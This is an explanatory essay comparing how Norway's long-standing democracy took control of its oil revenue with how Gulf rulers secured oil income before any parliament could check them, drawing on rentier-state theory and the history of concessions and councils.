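# Democratic institutions before or after a resource windfall: Norway and the Gulf monarchies

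## The question and the terms it needs

Norway and the monarchies on the Arabian side of the Persian Gulf all draw large incomes from petroleum. Norway is a parliamentary democracy, while hereditary rulers govern Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates in which Abu Dhabi holds most of the oil. Norwegians had been electing a parliament for a century and a half when drillers struck oil under their part of the North Sea. In the Gulf, the oil money mostly went to ruling families first, and elected bodies either came later, with little power, or were never created.

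Norway and Qatar show the contrast most clearly. Petroleum gives citizens of both countries a high standard of living, and Freedom House's *Qatar* (2026), a country report by an American organisation that scores political freedom, ranks Qatari citizens among the wealthiest people in the world. Norwegians who dislike how their government handles the oil money can vote against it, and a new parliament can change the rules. Qataris cannot vote out their government, because the emir holds all executive and legislative authority, ultimately controls the courts, and permits no political parties.

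The comparison is about citizens, so it leaves out most people living in Qatar, who are noncitizens with no political rights and limited access to economic opportunity.

### Who gets the money, and who can change the division

These two questions are separate, though people often treat them as one. A government that pays for schools, housing and public jobs has shared its oil wealth, but the citizens who receive these benefits may have no way to stop it from withdrawing them. The two questions have four possible combinations of answers.

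| | Citizens can change the division | Citizens cannot change the division |
|---|---|---|
| **Most citizens share in the income** | Norway | Qatar, UAE |
| **A small group keeps most of it** | No clear case | Equatorial Guinea |

Equatorial Guinea is a small oil exporter on the west coast of Central Africa. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of Economic Freedom* (2026) lists its output at $20,494 per head, adjusted for local prices. That average is a poor guide to how a typical citizen lives, because the president's family holds both the oil wealth and the political power, according to Freedom House's *Equatorial Guinea* (2026). The president has ruled since taking power in a coup in 1979. The country holds elections, but they are not free or fair.

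The empty cell is logically possible, since voters could leave oil income with a few private owners and keep the power to reverse that decision. The United States in its early oil decades is perhaps the closest example, because private landowners there could own the oil under their land, but it fits awkwardly.

Qatar and the UAE are cases of *sharing wealth without power*, which means giving people income and services that they cannot defend by vote, law or organised pressure. Kuwait, by contrast, had an elected parliament that often challenged the government, until the emir dissolved it in 2024. *Freedom in the World 2026* reports that his government then ruled without a legislature throughout 2025 and revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people (Freedom House, 2026). In a state that distributes its benefits to citizens, a government with that power can also take away people's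 benefits.

### Rent, rentier states, windfalls and checks

*Rent* is income from a resource above the cost of producing it. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70, and $15 covers the wells, the wages and an ordinary return for the company that drills. The other $55 is rent, which whoever owns the ground can claim without any extra work.

A *rentier state* lives mainly on rents from outside the country rather than on taxing its own people. Economists in the early twentieth century used the term for European states that lent money to other governments. The Iranian scholar Hossein Mahdavy gave it its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran's economy, applying it to any state that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi narrowed the term in *The Rentier State*, a 1987 volume he edited with Giacomo Luciani. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross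 (2001) lists Beblawi's conditions: foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help generate it while the majority distribute or use it.

Under these conditions, money that emigrants send home does not make a rentier state, because it comes from abroad but goes to families. Most farm exports don't qualify either, since they employ many people and the proceeds go mainly to private sellers. Copper or diamonds can qualify as easily as oil. Canal fees can too, which is why some scholars have counted Egypt as a rentier state.

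Norway exports a great deal of oil but is not a rentier state in this sense, because it also taxes its people. In Ross's figures, mostly for 1995, fuel exports came to about 13 percent of the economy in Norway, 34 percent in Saudi Arabia, 38 percent in Oman and 46 percent in Kuwait. Norway and Kuwait therefore differ greatly in their dependence on oil as well as in their institutions, which affects any comparison between them.

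A *windfall* is a large rise in income that comes from a discovery, a price jump or a technology, not from the work of most citizens. Oil states have had windfalls from both discoveries and price jumps. *Rethinking the Rentier States and Democracy* (Ajili and HasaniChenar, 2022) recounts that the Iranian revolution took more than two million barrels a day off the world market between late 1978 and mid-1979. This helped set off the decade's second oil boom, which made exporters in other countries richer.

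*Checks* are bodies and rules that can refuse, inspect or remove those who govern, such as elections, parliaments with budget power, courts, auditors and a free press. An advisory council that may only comment on a budget is a weak check. A *sovereign wealth fund* is an investment fund owned by a state, and is not itself a check. Norway, Kuwait, Qatar and Abu Dhabi all have such funds, but Norway differs from the others in who can change the fund's rules.

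### The tax argument

The oldest explanation of why oil rulers face so few checks on their power starts with taxation. Suppose a ruler needs 100 a year for soldiers and officials and raises all of it from merchants and landowners. If they threaten to withhold 40, he can send soldiers to collect it, which is expensive and makes enemies, or he can offer the taxpayers something in return, such as a council that approves new taxes and inspects the accounts. He has a reason to accept the council if he would lose less by it than by fighting.

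Now an oil company starts to pay the same ruler 200 a year. He can abolish the taxes and still have twice his old income. The merchants' threat no longer works, because he doesn't need what they could withhold. They also have less of a grievance once the taxes are gone.

Mahdavy made the central point briefly at the end of his essay. As Smith and Waldner summarise it in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, a government that can expand without taxing its citizens is independent of them and has more money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers, including Beblawi and Luciani, turned the idea into the slogan "no representation without taxation". Ross credits Luciani with the argument about taxes in particular.

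Most of the supporting history comes from early modern England and France, where scholars have traced demands for representation to the crown's attempts to raise money. Some evidence also comes from the Middle East. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants, and Laurie Brand's argument that pressure for representation grew in Jordan in the 1980s, when foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell.

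But Ross also quotes John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of how rulers spent the money. Heavy taxes produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but the revolts did not turn into pressure for democracy. If Waterbury is right, taking away the oil would not have given the Gulf monarchies parliaments. To win a parliament, taxpayers also need a way to act together and a ruler who would rather bargain than fight.

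The argument has a second gap, which matters more for Norway. The worked example explains why a ruler with oil may never have to create a check, but it does not show that oil destroys a check that already exists. Norwegian voters already had a parliament in the 1970s, so they did not have to withhold taxes to win one, and that parliament could write the country's oil laws. Whether oil money weakens existing checks is a separate question with its own evidence.

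### Which came first

The table compares when oil and elected bodies arrived. The first column gives the dates of the first commercial find and the start of exports, or of production for Norway. The Saudi oil dates come from Ajili and HasaniChenar. The other dates are common record, though some depend on what counts as an election.

| | Oil: find; first sales | First elected national body | First elected body with power over the budget |
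|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1969; 1971 | 1814 | 1814 |
| Kuwait | 1938; 1946 | 1938, a council chosen by leading families and gone within the year | 1963, the National Assembly |
| Saudi Arabia | 1938; 1939 | None | None |
| Qatar | 1939–40; 1949 | 2021, two thirds of the Shura Council | 2021, on paper |
| Abu Dhabi | 1958; 1962 | 2006, half of the UAE's Federal National Council, by a selected electorate | None |
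| Oman | 1962–64; 1967 | 2003 by all adult citizens; narrower electorates in the 1990s | None; the council may comment |

Norway's first parliament had a narrow electorate, and full suffrage for men and women took another century, but both were in place more than fifty years before the oil windfall. Qatar, at the other extreme, held its first national legislative election 72 years after it first exported oil, and a constitutional change in 2024 ended those elections.

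Kuwait fits the pattern least well. Its 1938 council met before the country had exported any oil, and it claimed authority over the budget during the few months it existed. The later National Assembly was a real check by regional standards. In 2024 the emir suspended constitutional provisions that International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, describes as unique in the Gulf for the powers they gave to parliament. He said the suspension could last up to four years.

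The money also arrived earlier than export dates suggest, because companies paid Gulf rulers for concessions (the right to search for oil) before anyone had found it. The Saudi king reluctantly signed his first oil concession in 1933 because he was short of funds.

### How the countries score now

The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, from a research group at the University of Gothenburg, scores 179 countries for 2025. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part measures whether citizens choose their rulers in real elections. The liberal part measures legal protections and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the government. V-Dem does not score Abu Dhabi separately from the UAE.

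| | Liberal Democracy Index | Rank of 179 | Electoral part | Liberal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.85 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Oman | 0.14 | 125 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Kuwait | 0.13 | 129 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Qatar | 0.09 | 151 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| UAE | 0.08 | 155 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 0.05 | 166 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 | 167 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The gap between Norway and the other countries is far larger than the uncertainty in the scores, but the gap between Oman and Kuwait is too small relative to that uncertainty to mean much.

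On the electoral part, Saudi Arabia and Qatar score lowest of all 179 countries, below Equatorial Guinea, where elections are held but are only a formality. On the liberal part, Qatar scores about three times as high as Equatorial Guinea. Freedom House finds a similar difference. It gives Qatar 25 points out of 100, including 18 for civil liberties, while its *Equatorial Guinea* page shows 5 points for civil liberties and none for political rights. "No power" therefore covers a range of situations, since a Qatari cannot remove the government but has somewhat more protection from it than an Equatorial Guinean does.

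Freedom House's *Kuwait* page gives the country a score of 30, one point lower than the year before. Kuwait still has the higher score of the two emirates, even without its parliament.

### Three claims about the order of events

Most research on these countries belongs to a wider debate about the *political resource curse*, the claimed tendency of oil or mineral income to make or keep states undemocratic. Oil might turn democracies into autocracies, or it might only help existing autocrats stay in power. Smith and Waldner complain that studies measuring different things are counted as support for a single theory. Oil might also have a *conditional effect*, one whose size or direction depends on a third factor. For Norway and the Gulf, the most important third factor is the institutions a country had before oil.

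The *institutions-first claim* is that the institutional checks in place before a windfall determine whether a country shares power along with the wealth. Ajili and HasaniChenar defend a version of this claim using the cases of Norway and Saudi Arabia. They argue that Norway stayed democratic because its political system and political culture were democratic before the oil came.

Smith and Waldner defend the main rival view, that the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and reflects that region's particular history. On this view, the monarchies' experience cannot establish a general law about oil.

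Some writers on artificial intelligence have applied the institutions-first claim to *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In essays on what they call the intelligence curse, they argue that checks must bind a superintelligence's *controller*, the person or small group whose instructions it would follow, before it makes that controller rich enough to do without everyone else's labour and taxes.

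## Norway: how an existing democracy took control of its oil

### Before the first find

A Norwegian assembly wrote the country's constitution in 1814, after Denmark ceded Norway to Sweden and before the Swedish king could take over. For the next 91 years Norway shared Sweden's king but had its own parliament, the Storting, which voted on taxes and spending and appointed auditors to inspect the accounts. The king still chose the ministers. In 1884 an impeachment court removed the prime minister and most of his cabinet for defying the Storting, and the king had to appoint the leader of the parliamentary majority. Since then, a government that loses the Storting's confidence has had to resign. Nearly all men could vote from 1898, and women could vote on the same terms from 1913.

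Voters also had organisations behind them. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, point to strong unions, a strong employers' association and elections that give parties seats in proportion to their votes. Proportional elections tend to bring many parties into parliament, so a government that wanted to hand the oil income to a small group would have needed support from parties whose voters stood to lose. The three economists add that Norway had a well-functioning civil service, and that union branches inside the oil companies monitor management. Norway had all these institutions at once, so we cannot tell from its history alone which mattered most.

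Norwegians had also fought over a natural rent before oil, when electricity made waterfalls valuable around 1900. A good waterfall produces power more cheaply than coal, and whoever owns it keeps the difference. In Norway the owner was usually the farmer whose land the river crossed, and companies, many with foreign money, were buying the farmers out.

In 1906, a year after Norway left the union with Sweden, the Storting passed an emergency act requiring foreigners and limited companies to get a government licence before buying a waterfall. Laws of 1909 and 1917 limited a private company's licence to a fixed term, at first 60 to 80 years, after which the dam and the power station passed to the state without payment. The company also had to pay annual fees and supply some of its power cheaply to the local municipality. One owner argued in court that the transfer to the state took property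 without compensation, which the constitution forbids. The Supreme Court narrowly rejected his case in 1918.

Grytten and Hunnes (2021), in *Ethics, resource rent, environment and petroleum policy*, treat these concession laws as one root of the later oil policy. The state had already established that it could let private companies develop a resource while keeping much of the rent for the public. Oil was easier in one respect, because the seabed, unlike the waterfalls, had no private owners.

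### The claim of 1963 and the licences of 1965

Few people expected to find oil off Norway. According to Norsk Petroleum's *Norway’s petroleum history*, an official account, the Geological Survey of Norway told the Foreign Ministry in 1958 that it could rule out coal, oil or sulphur there. A large gas find at Groningen in the Netherlands changed minds the following year. In October 1962 the American company Phillips Petroleum offered $160,000 a month for a licence covering Norway's part of the North Sea. The authorities took this as a bid for exclusive rights and refused to give the whole continental shelf to one company.

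Denmark, by contrast, had given the A P Møller group a sole 50-year concession for the entire country, including the seabed, according to Industriminne Ekofisk's *Norway declares sovereignty over continental shelf* (2019), part of a history of the Ekofisk field. Denmark was just as democratic as Norway, so having an elected parliament did not by itself determine how a country allocated its oil rights.

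Einar Gerhardsen's Labour government proclaimed sovereignty over the continental shelf in May 1963, as the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Norway's oil history in 5 minutes* records. In June the Storting passed a short act on the shelf's resources. Mondaq's *Norwegian oil and gas technology and know how driving deep water activity* quotes its central words: "The right to submarine natural resources is vested in the State". The act let the government decide who could explore.

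Labour had no majority in the Storting, so the other parties could have voted the act down. They could also remove the government, and did so that August over a fatal accident at a state-owned coal mine in the Arctic islands of Svalbard. Britain and Denmark also had to agree on where Norway's part of the seabed ended, and they accepted a line midway between the coasts in March 1965.

The first licensing round opened the next month. The government offered 278 blocks of seabed, each up to 500 square kilometres, and received eleven applications, according to Industriminne Ekofisk's *First licensing round*. It awarded 22 licences covering 78 blocks. Industriminne Frigg's *First NCS licensing round* (2017) reports that industry minister Karl Trasti considered the applicants' finances, their experience and what they would contribute to the Norwegian economy. Licence holders had to run operations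 from bases in Norway and use Norwegian firms and workers wherever these could compete on price and time.

The Storting had no vote on individual licences. It could only change the law or dismiss the ministers. Labour lost the election that September, a few weeks after the awards, and the coalition that replaced it left the licences in place.

### After Ekofisk: control first, revenue second

Just before Christmas 1969, Phillips told the authorities that it had found Ekofisk, one of the largest offshore oil fields in the world. The Storting's industry committee responded in June 1971 with ten principles, known in Norway as the ten oil commandments (Mehlum and colleagues date them to 1970). The committee called for national control of all activity on the shelf, new industries based on petroleum, and a state oil company. Companies were, as a rule, to bring the oil and gas to Norway, and they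 were not to burn off usable gas. The principles were not law, and any later Storting could have dropped them, but parties of both the left and the right had backed them.

In June 1972 the Storting voted unanimously to create Statoil, a wholly state-owned company that would look for oil and sell it, and the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which would regulate the industry, including Statoil. A ministry kept charge of policy. The Storting separated these roles because a company that inspects its own platforms and reports its own reserves can hide its mistakes. The state also took a 50 percent share in every new licence. The Storting later gained the right to consider a higher or lower share, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Energy.

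The split did not stop Statoil from becoming a political power. Its first chief executive, Arve Johnsen, was an experienced Labour politician, and under him the company used its political weight to win special advantages in licensing, according to Thurber and Istad's *Norway's Evolving Champion*. After oil prices rose in 1979–80, Statoil seemed as if it might grow to a quarter of the Norwegian economy, according to the trade magazine World Oil (2016). A Conservative-led government then agreed with Labour to divide the company's oil and gas holdings. From 1985, Statoil kept part of them, and the rest became the State's Direct Financial Interest, a portfolio whose income goes straight to the state.

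Thurber and Istad call the development of the Norwegian oil sector "a messy affair rife with conflict and uncertainty". They credit competition between socialist and conservative parties with helping the system add checks as they were needed. The most important check on Statoil came thirteen years after the company was founded. This complicates the institutions-first claim, because Norway did not have every check in place before the money arrived. The older institutions mattered because they gave Statoil's critics a way to create the new check.

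In early 1974, after oil prices had roughly quadrupled within months, the finance ministry presented a white paper (a policy report) to the Storting, Norway's parliament. The ministry proposed a moderate pace of extraction, with a ceiling of about 90 million tonnes of oil and gas a year, and said that the income should help build a "qualitatively better society". The Storting broadly accepted the plan. Output stayed below the ceiling for more than a decade, so politicians never had to make a hard choice about enforcing it. According to Thurber and Istad, politicians throughout the early years cared more about controlling the industry than about getting as much money as possible out of it.

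Once oil prices had jumped, the 1965 terms left the companies with enormous profits, and Norway's politicians wanted a larger share. In June 1975 the Storting passed a special tax of 25 percent on top of the ordinary tax on company profits. The companies complained that Norway was changing the terms after they had invested. They could lobby, sue or leave, but they could not block the vote. Gylfason (2010) estimates in *Oil Management* that the state has since taken about 80 percent of the oil rent.

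### Two decades without a fund

During the international recession of the mid-1970s, Norwegian governments borrowed abroad to protect jobs and incomes, expecting to repay the loans with oil revenue. By 1978 the debt had grown so large that the government froze wages and prices. Gylfason writes that Norway learned "the hard way in the 1970s" to use only a small part of its oil income for current needs.

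Some of the borrowing was easier to justify. Mehlum and colleagues link the foreign deficit of those years to the cost of building the oil industry, and platforms and pipelines eventually pay for themselves. But no check stopped a majority from spending income before it arrived. Elections let voters replace a government that overspends, but much of this spending was popular, so they had less reason to do so.

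In 1983, a government committee under Hermod Skånland, a central banker, recommended a fund for oil revenue. When the oil price collapsed in 1986, the Conservative-led government asked the Storting for a higher petrol tax to help replace the lost revenue, lost the vote and resigned. The Storting did not pass the law creating the Petroleum Fund, now called the Government Pension Fund Global, until 1990.

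All of the state's net income from petroleum goes into the fund, and each year the Storting votes a transfer back to the ordinary budget to cover the gap between the state's other income and its spending. The state therefore cannot build up the fund while borrowing to pay its bills. This rule also kept the fund empty for as long as covering the gap took all of the oil income. The first deposit came in 1996, 27 years after the Ekofisk find and 25 years after production began. How much Norway lost by waiting depends partly on how one values the roads, schools and pensions that the money paid for in the meantime.

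For its first years the fund had no rule on how much the Storting should take out. In 2001 a minority Labour government under Jens Stoltenberg proposed one, and most of the Storting agreed. Under the rule, the state should over time spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government then estimated at 4 percent a year. In 2017 a Conservative-led government lowered the estimate to 3 percent, starting with the 2018 budget, as the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* shows. At the time, the finance ministry was held by the Progress Party, which Gylfason names as the one exception to the old agreement on limiting oil spending.

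The rule is a guideline, not a law, so its survival needs explaining. Mehlum and colleagues count 15 changes of cabinet between 1970 and 2011, 13 of which moved power between left and right. They suggest that ministers who expect to lose office soon have reason to settle for rules their opponents will keep. Voters may have been less content. Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, asked whether dissatisfaction over the oil wealth, and its connection with trust in politicians, might be Norway's own resource curse.

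### One budget year: 2024

An oil company with a taxable profit of 100 kroner first pays ordinary company tax of 22 percent, which leaves 78 kroner. It then pays the special tax, now 71.8 percent, on that remainder, which comes to 56 kroner. In total it pays 78 kroner in tax and keeps 22. Norsk Petroleum's *The government's revenues* gives these rates and explains that the state also earns money as an owner, through its direct holdings and its 67 percent stake in Equinor, which was called Statoil until 2018.

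The table follows the money for the whole country, using the government's own accounts in *Fiscal policy in 2026*.

| Norway, 2024 | Billion kroner |
|---|---|
| Taxes on petroleum | 420.3 |
| Other petroleum income, mostly from the state's own holdings | 330.3 |
| State spending on petroleum | −48.5 |
| **Net petroleum income, all paid into the fund** | **702.2** |
| Transfer from the fund to the ordinary budget | −346.5 |
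| **New money left in the fund** | **355.7** |

The fund was worth 15,761 billion kroner at the start of 2024, and the rule allowed the Storting to use roughly 3 percent of that, or 473 billion. To judge whether the Storting kept to the rule, the finance ministry estimates what the budget gap would have been in a normal year. It doesn't use the cash transfer, which rises in a recession as tax income falls. The estimate for 2024 was 410 billion kroner, or 2.6 percent of the fund, which was about 60 billion below the guideline.

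Ordinary taxes from mainland Norway (the economy apart from oil, gas and international shipping) brought in 1,398 billion kroner, or 60 percent of the state's total revenue of 2,324 billion. That total excludes the interest and dividends that the fund earned that year, about 403 billion. Including them lowers the share from ordinary taxes to 51 percent.

By either measure, the Norwegian state needs its taxpayers' money, and the tax argument implies that they will keep some power over it. But they pay for a shrinking share of the state's budget. Spending from the fund, by the same normal-year estimate, covered 21.5 percent of the budget in 2024 and 26.8 percent in the government's proposal for 2026. The fund invests only abroad, so Norway has started to resemble a rentier state in the term's oldest sense, a country that lives partly on income from its foreign investments.

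The rule also slows the flow of any new windfall into the budget. In October 2025 the government expected 521 billion kroner of net petroleum income for 2026. By May it expected 686 billion, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026). ArcticToday's *Norway raises oil gas revenue forecast to 78 billion for 2026* reports that the government had raised its forecast for the average oil price from $67 to $91 a barrel. Without such a rule, a government could have spent the extra 165 billion at once. Under the 3 percent rule, the extra money adds about 5 billion a year to what the state can spend, for as long as the fund lasts.

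### Who controls the fund today

At the end of September 2026 the fund held 22,014 billion kroner, about 3.9 million for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Citizens elect the Storting, which makes the fund's law and decides the yearly transfer, but they have no individual accounts in the fund and cannot withdraw a share. The Ministry of Finance sets the main investment rules, including which market index the fund must broadly follow and how far it may deviate from that index. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the money through its branch Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which chooses the investments within those limits.

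An ordinary majority in the Storting could change all of this, including the spending rule. People who worry that a majority will overspend will see that as a weakness. If no majority could alter the fund or its rules, overspending would be less likely, but voters would lose their say over most of the country's savings.

The latest argument about the fund concerns its technology shares. Technology companies made up about 32 percent of its shares in mid-2026, up from 20 percent five years earlier, the American magazine Observer reports. In September the central bank's governor and the head of NBIM advised the finance ministry against capping holdings in any one company or sector. They argued that caps could reduce the fund's returns and would be a poor way to limit its exposure to artificial intelligence. However, Otaviano Canuto, a former World Bank vice president, told Observer that the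 fund spreads its investments across the market but remains exposed to the market as a whole.

In 2025 NBIM modelled a scenario in which AI disappointed investors and estimated that the fund could lose 35 percent of its value. A loss of that size from the fund's September 2026 value would cut the sum available under the 3 percent rule from 660 billion kroner a year to about 430 billion. The difference is more than a tenth of the state's annual spending, although the guideline lets the government spread the adjustment over several years. The fund's managers can give public advice on this risk, but the ministry decides whether to accept it, and the Storting can overrule the ministry.

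The Storting also bargains over the spending itself. Stoltenberg, who introduced the rule as prime minister and is now finance minister, presented the 2027 budget on 7 October 2026, according to Stortinget's *Statsbudsjettet 2027* (2026). He proposed to take 608.4 billion kroner from the fund, up from 583.4 billion in 2026. The government puts the withdrawal at 2.7 percent of the fund's value, according to Solsvik and Wagner's Reuters report, *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen* (2026). His Labour government has no majority and must negotiate with four other parties to pass the budget. In the talks over the 2026 budget, its allies on the left won a commission on the economy after oil and a slower end to a tax exemption for electric cars, according to CTV News' *Norway to examine scenarios for post oil economy*.

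### Whether other countries could copy it

Grytten and Hunnes conclude that Norway escaped the resource curse because of its strong institutions. The historians Sanders and Sandvik (2015), in *Avoiding the resource curse*, find it hard to say whether it has escaped, because the country still relies so heavily on oil and gas. Gylfason sees weak symptoms of "Dutch disease", in which a resource boom drives up a country's currency and costs and squeezes its other exporters. He writes that Norway's exports are barely larger relative to the economy than they were before oil, and that it has no world-famous technology company of the kind its neighbours built. These doubts concern the economy more than the division of power, where Norway's record is much stronger.

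In *Avoiding the resource curse the case Norway* (2013), Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who has advised the finance ministry, describes how the country manages its oil money. In a passage quoted in The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays on AI, he says it is hard to assess how far other countries could copy Norway, especially those at a very different stage of political and economic development. He points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, and it had an effective civil service with little corruption, working courts, and a press that followed what the government was doing.

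A government can adopt a spending rule or set up a fund within a year or two, but it cannot acquire a history like Norway's that quickly. *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, a comparison of ten oil countries, notes that development agencies have nonetheless considered recommending Norway's split between ministry, regulator and oil company to other producers. Thurber and Istad warn against treating the split as a formula, since Norway's version depended on an open democracy and on officials who had regulated natural resources before. Norway also had an industrial economy and found its oil late, and some scholars give those facts more weight than its politics.

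Gylfason observes that Norway has managed its fisheries badly, although it handled its oil well. He thinks governments deliberately held back the fishing fleet's efficiency to keep people employed in the north. He explains the difference by arguing that a new system is easier to build when nobody has an interest in the old one. Fishing communities had votes and livelihoods to defend long before anyone tried to reform the industry, while in 1963 hardly any Norwegian voter earned a living from North Sea oil.

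## The Gulf: how rulers came to control oil before parliaments could

Hardly anyone in the Gulf earned a living from oil in 1930 either. But each state's ruler could sign away the drilling rights to its whole territory without a parliament's consent.

### Merchants, customs and British treaties

The coastal towns depended on pearls and trade. Merchants supplied the pearling boats, lent money to the divers and sold the catch in Bombay. The ruler collected customs duties and a tax on pearling, and when this revenue ran short he asked the merchants for a loan or a gift.

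Merchants who disliked a ruler's terms could leave or refuse to pay. Pearling boats could work from another port, and divers who owed a merchant money usually went with him. Around 1910, several of Kuwait's richest pearl merchants sailed to Bahrain in protest after their ruler, Mubarak al-Sabah, demanded money and fighting men. He had to back down to persuade them to return.

No law gave the merchants this influence. Herb (2016) argues in *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly* that Mubarak had already escaped much of it. Earlier rulers had relied on merchants' contributions, but Mubarak built a customs house and could levy a tax. He also had income from date plantations in Iraq. John Lorimer, a British official who compiled a gazetteer of the Gulf in that decade, called his rule "personal and absolute".

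This complicates the tax argument, because a new tax made the ruler freer decades before oil. The argument only works if taxpayers can withhold payment, and a merchant could not easily avoid a customs house at his own port. He could still deprive the ruler of revenue by taking his ships elsewhere, as the merchants of 1910 did, but oil later removed that threat too.

Britain influenced who counted as the government. To protect the sea route to India, it signed treaties with the rulers along the coast, including Mubarak of Kuwait in 1899. The rulers promised not to give up land or deal with other foreign powers without British consent, and in return Britain protected them. British officials therefore treated a single member of each ruling family as if he were the state. They cared less about which member it was, and signed with Mubarak even though he had taken power in 1896 by killing two of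 his brothers.

British protection also kept larger neighbours away. Manara Magazine's *Kuwait state formation* (2022) describes the British presence as a buffer for Kuwait until independence in 1961. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, was conquered by the al-Saud family between 1902 and 1934, and in the last years before oil the king depended heavily on fees from pilgrims to Mecca.

### What the concessions changed

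In December 1934 Mubarak's grandson, Sheikh Ahmad al-Jabir, signed a 75-year concession with the Kuwait Oil Company, which a British and an American firm owned jointly. The company paid him 475,000 rupees at once, about £36,000. It owed him a smaller sum each year until it found oil, and after that a royalty on every ton. The payments went to Ahmad himself, because Kuwait had no public treasury separate from the ruler's own money.

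Qatar's ruler signed an oil concession in 1935 that gave him an income. As part of the bargain, Britain strengthened its protection of him by promising to defend him against attack by land, and it recognised his chosen son as heir.

By then, Japanese cultured pearls and the world depression had already ruined the pearl trade, so the merchants who used to lend money to rulers were losing their wealth. Their political influence would probably have begun to decline even without oil.

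The payments stayed modest until exports started. Kuwait's oil income then rose from under $1 million in 1946 to about $169 million in 1953. The ruler no longer needed loans from the merchants, who now sought contracts from him. Jill Crystal's study of Kuwait and Qatar, *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), describes this arrangement as "a trade of wealth for formal power", in which the merchants withdrew from formal politics and the rulers helped them get rich.

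The Kuwaiti state bought land from citizens at inflated prices. The law also reserved much of commerce for Kuwaitis, so foreign firms had to work through local partners or agents. Kuwait's merchants gained more from the change than Qatar's, which Crystal traces to their position before oil, when Kuwait's merchant class was strong and independent of the ruler, while Qatar's was small and dependent on theirs.

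The arrangement was tacit, so a merchant who thought the ruler had broken it had no formal agreement to enforce in court. Other citizens received state jobs, free schools and clinics, and cheap housing and electricity on similar terms.

### The assemblies of 1938

Drillers struck oil at Burgan in Kuwait in February 1938, and by early July Kuwait had an elected legislative council. The discovery was only part of the reason. Merchants already resented Sheikh Ahmad's trading monopolies and his neglect of schools. Newspapers and radio in neighbouring Iraq were attacking him, and that spring his men had flogged a Kuwaiti critic.

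The heads of about 150 leading families chose the council's 14 members. Its president was the ruler's cousin, Abdullah al-Salim. *Forty Years of the Kuwaiti Constitution A Gulf Experiment in Democracy*, an article in the state-published Kuwaiti magazine Al-Arabi, presents him as a sincere supporter of the people's right to a say. He was also a rival of Ahmad's, which gave him another reason to back the council.

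Ahmad signed a short basic law that named the people as the source of authority. It gave the council power over the budget, courts, schools and public security, and required the council's consent for treaties, concessions and monopolies. The council abolished several taxes and monopolies, opened schools and dismissed unpopular officials.

According to Herb, Ahmad had little choice at first, because the merchants, most of his own family and the British political agent all supported the movement. The coalition broke up when the council tried to take the oil payments. Britain withdrew its support because it did not want a new body to control the oil revenue, and this gave Ahmad's relatives an opportunity to move against the council.

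He dissolved it in December 1938 and allowed another election, which returned many of the same men. He then offered the new council a constitution that would have reduced it to giving advice, and its members rejected it. In March 1939 he closed that council too. His forces shot one opponent dead and jailed several members, and others fled to Iraq.

Dubai did not find oil until 1966, but by 1938 its ruler, Saeed al-Maktoum, was already collecting rents. An oil company paid him for the right to search, and the British airline Imperial Airways paid to land its flying boats on the creek that divides the town. Merchants and some of his cousins objected that he kept this income for himself. Soon the cousins' armed followers held Deira, on one side of the creek, and Saeed held the other.

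In October 1938 Saeed accepted a council of 15 members. The agreement set aside an eighth of the state's revenue for the ruler and put the rest under the council's control. The council reorganised the customs service, opened schools and started a municipality. By March 1939 it was trying to limit Saeed to a fixed allowance. Later that month his son's wedding in Deira gave his Bedouin supporters a reason to enter that side of town, and they seized it. Saeed then suppressed the council and drove several of its main backers into exile. Herb writes that the British had been ambivalent but eventually sided with the ruler.

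In Bahrain, which had found oil in 1932, a similar movement never won a council. British officials largely ran the administration, so a challenge to the ruler also threatened them, and they blocked the movement.

These events give some support to the institutions-first claim. Both councils tried to take over the state's income while it was still small, and if Kuwait's had survived, it would have had eight years to establish itself before oil exports began. But the rulers won because they had the support of Britain, armed men and, in Kuwait, their own relatives. Oil wealth was not the cause, since they had very little of it yet.

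Even if the council had survived, it might not have served most citizens. The 150 families might have kept the oil money for themselves, at least until other Kuwaitis forced them to widen the vote. Norway's Storting also began with a narrow electorate, but Norway widened the vote before it had any oil income to divide.

### Government by relatives

The relatives who helped Ahmad received most of the senior posts in government in return. Herb writes that members of the al-Sabah family held very few such posts in Kuwait before 1938 and most of them after 1939. Ruling families elsewhere in the Gulf later copied this arrangement, which he calls *dynastic monarchy*. As oil money paid for new ministries, the rulers' brothers, sons and cousins took the important ones, especially defence, the interior and foreign affairs.

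A prince with a ministry has an income and jobs to hand out, so he has a reason to defend the system even if he dislikes the ruler. The family can also replace a ruler who fails. In 1966 Abu Dhabi's ruling family, with British help, removed Sheikh Shakhbut, who distrusted the new oil income and spent little of it. His brother Zayed took over and spent generously. People in Abu Dhabi got the houses, schools and hospitals they had been waiting for, but they had no part in replacing the ruler.

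This gave later rulers one reason to share oil income. Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2018) suggest in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?* that rulers also allocate benefits according to how much trouble each group could cause. Political settlements from before oil also helped some rulers make a believable promise to share the income.

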